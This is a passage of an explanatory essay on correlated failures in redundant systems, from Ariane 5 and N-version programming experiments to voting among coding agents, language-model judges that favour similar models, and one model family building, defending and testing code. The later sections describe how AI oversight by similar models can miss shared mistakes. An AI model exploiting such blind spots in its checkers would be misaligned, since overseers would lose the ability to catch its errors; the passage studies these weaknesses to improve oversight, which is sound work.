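With $q = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.0001$ and three models, the limit is 0.21³, or about 0.9 per cent, and it holds for at least 99 per cent of training sets. The limit is useless for cases that the method usually gets wrong, since models trained with new seeds will mostly make the same mistake.

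The data needed for replicability grow roughly with $1/\rho^2$ or faster, so cutting $\rho$ by a factor of ten takes at least about a hundred times as much data. Cohen and colleagues recommend collecting enough data to give each model its own set, unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

Splitting a fixed amount of data between models can still be worthwhile, because although each model is less accurate, their errors are less correlated. For some learning methods, if the rules the method can choose from include a perfectly accurate one, two models trained on separate halves have a lower guaranteed limit on joint error than one model trained on all the data and used twice. The gain is greatest for cases that a model gets wrong only occasionally. If each model trained on half the data has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, both misjudge it 1 per cent of the time,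 but if the chance is 90 per cent, both misjudge it 81 per cent of the time.

These results assume that the models share only their training data. That assumption fails when firms fine-tune the same pretrained model on separate data, because each copy starts with what that model had already learned or missed. Cohen and colleagues leave shared pretrained components to future work, so their guarantees don't yet apply to many of the products that companies build on language models.

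## Backups and checkers that share a weakness

The usual remedy for a fragile part is a backup, which helps only to the extent that it keeps working when the main part fails. Ariane 5 had a backup inertial unit, but it ran the same software as the main one and had already shut down for the same reason.

Suppose each of two parts fails with probability $p$, and their failures have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then

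$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose a main part and its backup each fail with probability $p$. Both fail with probability $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the parts always fail together. With $p = 0.05$, both fail 0.25 per cent of the time if they are independent. If $\rho$ is 0.5, both fail 2.6 per cent of the time, and the backup is more likely than not to fail when the main part does.

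When failures are rare, $p^2$ is tiny and the joint rate is close to $\rho p$. Making both parts twice as reliable then only halves the joint rate, instead of dividing it by four. Very reliable systems are therefore the most sensitive to a small correlation. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion uses. A correlation of 0.01 raises that rate to about once in ten million.

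Software engineers borrowed the idea of spare parts from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that spares work well against physical wear because parts wear out independently, but cautions that this doesn't automatically carry over to software. Two copies of a program have the same bugs from the start.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

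N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed in 1978, tries to avoid shared weaknesses by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and a voter picks the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

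For an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18, all in Pascal and from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. They gave each student 15 worked examples and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

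The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

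The students made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times, including all 37 times that it made another version fail. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The common faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis all involved both universities, so a habit taught at only one of them can't explain those faults.

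Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered a general explanation in 1985. Some inputs are hard for every program, just as some job applicants look weak to every firm. If one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others, two programs will both fail on one input in 4,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only one in four million.

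### The dispute over the result

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had tested a casual way of writing programs, not N-version programming as they practised it. They objected to the short specification, the class-project setting and what they considered weak testing. They also cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with six versions in six languages, in which they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

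About five years after the first publication, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many faults in their own data had done this. The UCLA researchers had not published how often their six programs failed, and Knight and Leveson's programs had failed less often than those in earlier UCLA experiments with available failure rates.

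Their best evidence came from a NASA-led group that included Kelly. The group also rejected independence, using 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. This makes it hard to blame the original result on careless procedure, though all these experiments used students. But Cai, Lyu and Vouk later called fault correlation a "debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

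Voting helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed otherwise. The average version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004 per cent, so voting removed about 94 per cent of failures. If the versions had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been about 0.0001 per cent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than thirty. An error that large matters in aviation, where American regulators' standard for critical systems amounts to at most one failure in a billion hours of flight.

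### The same test with coding agents

Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to the method, because $N$ independent versions cost about $N$ times as much as one.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models between them. Each combination wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

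Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large if the points lie nearly in a line. Programs from different developers and in different languages made this mistake, and many failed on the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues then tried voting with every possible group of three programs. This reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of that gain comes from one very bad program, which produced 56 per cent of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged only about 173.

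About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. The other 32 per cent is close to what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs had the same bug, because a random group of three would then include at least two of them 31 per cent of the time. Voting corrected the mistakes of a single faulty program very well, but it could not help when two of the three programs were wrong in the same way.

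### How much mixing models helps

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), using 12 models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and formed groups from the rest. The average program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time. Voting raised this to 90 per cent in groups of three and 91 per cent in groups of five.

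They also calculated how large the gain from voting would have been if failures had been independent, and what share of it each kind of group achieved.

| Members of the group | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
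| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. But no mixture beat the best single model. Groups drawn from the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, were right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-OSS alone. Mixing models therefore works better than taking several votes from an average model, but a developer who already had the best model would have gained nothing from mixing here. The experiment did not include the largest models of 2026.

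The "possible gain" is calculated as if every test of a program were equally hard. As with the baselines that Jo and colleagues criticised, some of the shortfall may come from hard tests rather than anything the models have in common. This doesn't matter to a user who needs a correct answer, because the vote fails on a hard input either way.

Failures that look different can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same error: they relied on the overall size of a grid instead of the positions of the values in it.

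The formula for two parts is not enough to predict how a larger group will behave. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and each pair is wrong together 2 per cent of the time. All three are wrong together 2 per cent of the time if the pairs are wrong on the same questions, but never if each pair is wrong on different questions. The correlation between any two models is the same in both cases.

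*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that models all fail on the same question much more often than the correlations between pairs of models predict. Fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 mixed questions (3.3 per cent), while a standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11 per cent. On 200 harder questions, the observed rate was 3.0 per cent (6 questions) and the predicted rate was 0.5 per cent. Keeping only one model per provider did not close the gap. These counts are small, and a question with a faulty answer key would also look like a shared failure.

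If every model is wrong, a vote cannot produce the right answer, and neither can a router, which sends each question to one chosen model. The paper applies the same limit to mixtures of agents, in which models build on one another's answers. A model that rewrites several drafts could in principle find an answer that none of them contained, but it would have to reject the wrong answer they agreed on.

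### Judges that favour models like themselves

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, so a weakness the two models share can hide mistakes from people relying on the grade. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) studied this problem with nine models as judges and 39 other models.

They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. An earlier measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

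$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

If the two models match on 91 per cent of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to give confident answers more weight than less confident ones.

The judges had to mark written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Accurate models tend to resemble one another, so the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the model being judged, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model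 scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough if the judge and the model it grades make similar mistakes. The result is a correlation, though, and doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do so.

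Similarity also seems to reduce what one model can teach another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models had differed more before training.

Their most worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. If the trend continues, mistakes will become harder for people to spot just as other models become less likely to catch them.

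The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models and 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models. But the rise may not be due to age, because most of the newer models were closed and half were leading models, while most of the older ones were open and none was a leading model. The paper also measured overall agreement, not agreement on mistakes.

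Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in computer code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two results may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of about the same accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues also compared strong models with weak ones. A strong model avoids the simple errors that weak models have in common, so its failures will differ from theirs even if they resemble those of equally strong models.

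Comparing how models came to be is more promising than relying on their accuracy or brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a link between differences in how models produce their answers and how often they give the same wrong one. It uses other models to estimate how likely models are to choose each wrong answer, which deals with part of the baseline problem. None of these 2026 papers retests whether judges favour similar models, and the judges Goel and colleagues used all date from 2024.

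### One model family to write, defend and test

A software company may now use copies of models from the same family to write its code, look for weaknesses in it, and attack it. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that this removes the independence that makes separate checks worthwhile.

Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in task $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the tester misses it. The average chance that a flaw escapes both is

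$$\mathbb{E}[b\,t] = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

The covariance is positive if the builder and the tester struggle with the same tasks. Suppose 10 per cent of tasks are hard for both. On those, the builder introduces a flaw half the time and the tester would miss it 80 per cent of the time. On the rest, those rates are 2 and 10 per cent. Multiplying the two average rates would give an escaped flaw in 1.2 per cent of tasks, but the true figure is 4.2 per cent.

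A company could measure this by giving the tester two comparable sets of flaws, one from the builder and one from elsewhere. If the tester misses 40 per cent of the builder's flaws and 20 per cent of the others, it misses twice as many of the builder's flaws as its general record would suggest.

Parts of the argument rest on measurements. Ron, Nogueira and their colleagues showed that different models' programs fail together, and Goel and colleagues showed that judges favour similar models. Ghanem also cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs had security flaws, and every model made broadly the same errors. Ghanem hypothesises that models from one family fail together as builder, defender and tester, but nobody has measured this directly. Good evidence also shows that automated testing finds real flaws. In a 2025 competition run by the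 American defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities.

Buying the tester from another company may help less than expected, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public code and sometimes start from the same base models. A human reviewer is likely to have different blind spots, but can lose that advantage by reading the model's verdict first. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the model's.

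### Different parts that can do the same job

In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy in biology as the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job, and distinguished it from redundancy, in which identical parts do it. In the genetic code, for example, several different three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid. Degenerate parts can back each other up, but they usually have other jobs too, which may help explain why evolution keeps them. A part that serves only as a spare is easily lost, because a cell without it does just as well until the main part fails. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues saw in language models, where one layer compensated for another, looks more like degeneracy than redundancy.

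A car's handbrake is a degenerate backup for its footbrake. A hydraulic leak doesn't affect the handbrake's cable, whereas a second set of hydraulic brakes using the same fluid might fail with the first. The handbrake is a worse brake, but in an emergency it matters more that it still works after the leak.

In software, a tool that checks every memory access while a program runs doesn't depend on what language models have learned about how code usually looks, so it can catch a memory error that one model wrote and another missed in review. But it checks only memory accesses, so it won't detect that a program lets customers read one another's invoices if every access is valid. No checker that works from the specification can detect a mistake in the specification itself.

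The backup can also be a simpler way to stay safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement between them turned the lights red, so the system did not have to work out which program was right. A dangerous signal could get through only if both programs made the same mistake. This works on a railway because a stopped train is usually safe, but it would not have saved Ariane 5, which could not stop in flight.

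### The costs of diversity

Using a different part to avoid a shared weakness often means using a worse one. Suppose the best available model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a company adds two others that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. Even if the three models' errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 4.6 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the best model alone. The vote would improve on the best model only if the other two were each wrong less than 12.5 per cent of the time, and correlated errors make that requirement stricter. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, voting among five programs from one pair of weak models did worse than the average individual program.

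Diverse parts also need a switch or voter to connect them, and this is a new shared component. If two independent backups fail together only 0.25 per cent of the time, but the switch that chooses between them fails 1 per cent of the time, the system fails at least 1 per cent of the time.

Comparing the parts can also make them more alike. The UCLA experiment compared intermediate results as well as final answers, so its 64-page specification had to prescribe many of the algorithms and the values that each version calculated. Knight and Leveson thought this left little real diversity. Their own experiment needed a smaller compromise, which was to give all the students one function for comparing decimal numbers so that rounding differences would not look like failures. When Ron and colleagues reused that function, it made two equally valid ways of measuring an angle give different answers,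 and some programs failed.

How adding suppliers affects security depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a company sends every document to three suppliers' models for a vote, and each supplier has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of a break-in. An attacker who wants to corrupt the vote has to control two of them, and the chance of that is about 0.03 per cent. But an attacker who wants to read the documents needs only one, so the chance rises from 1 per cent with a single supplier to almost 3 per cent with three.

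The company could reduce this exposure by using one supplier at a time and keeping another in reserve. It would then give up the vote and have to test the reserve regularly, because an unused backup can stop working without anyone noticing.
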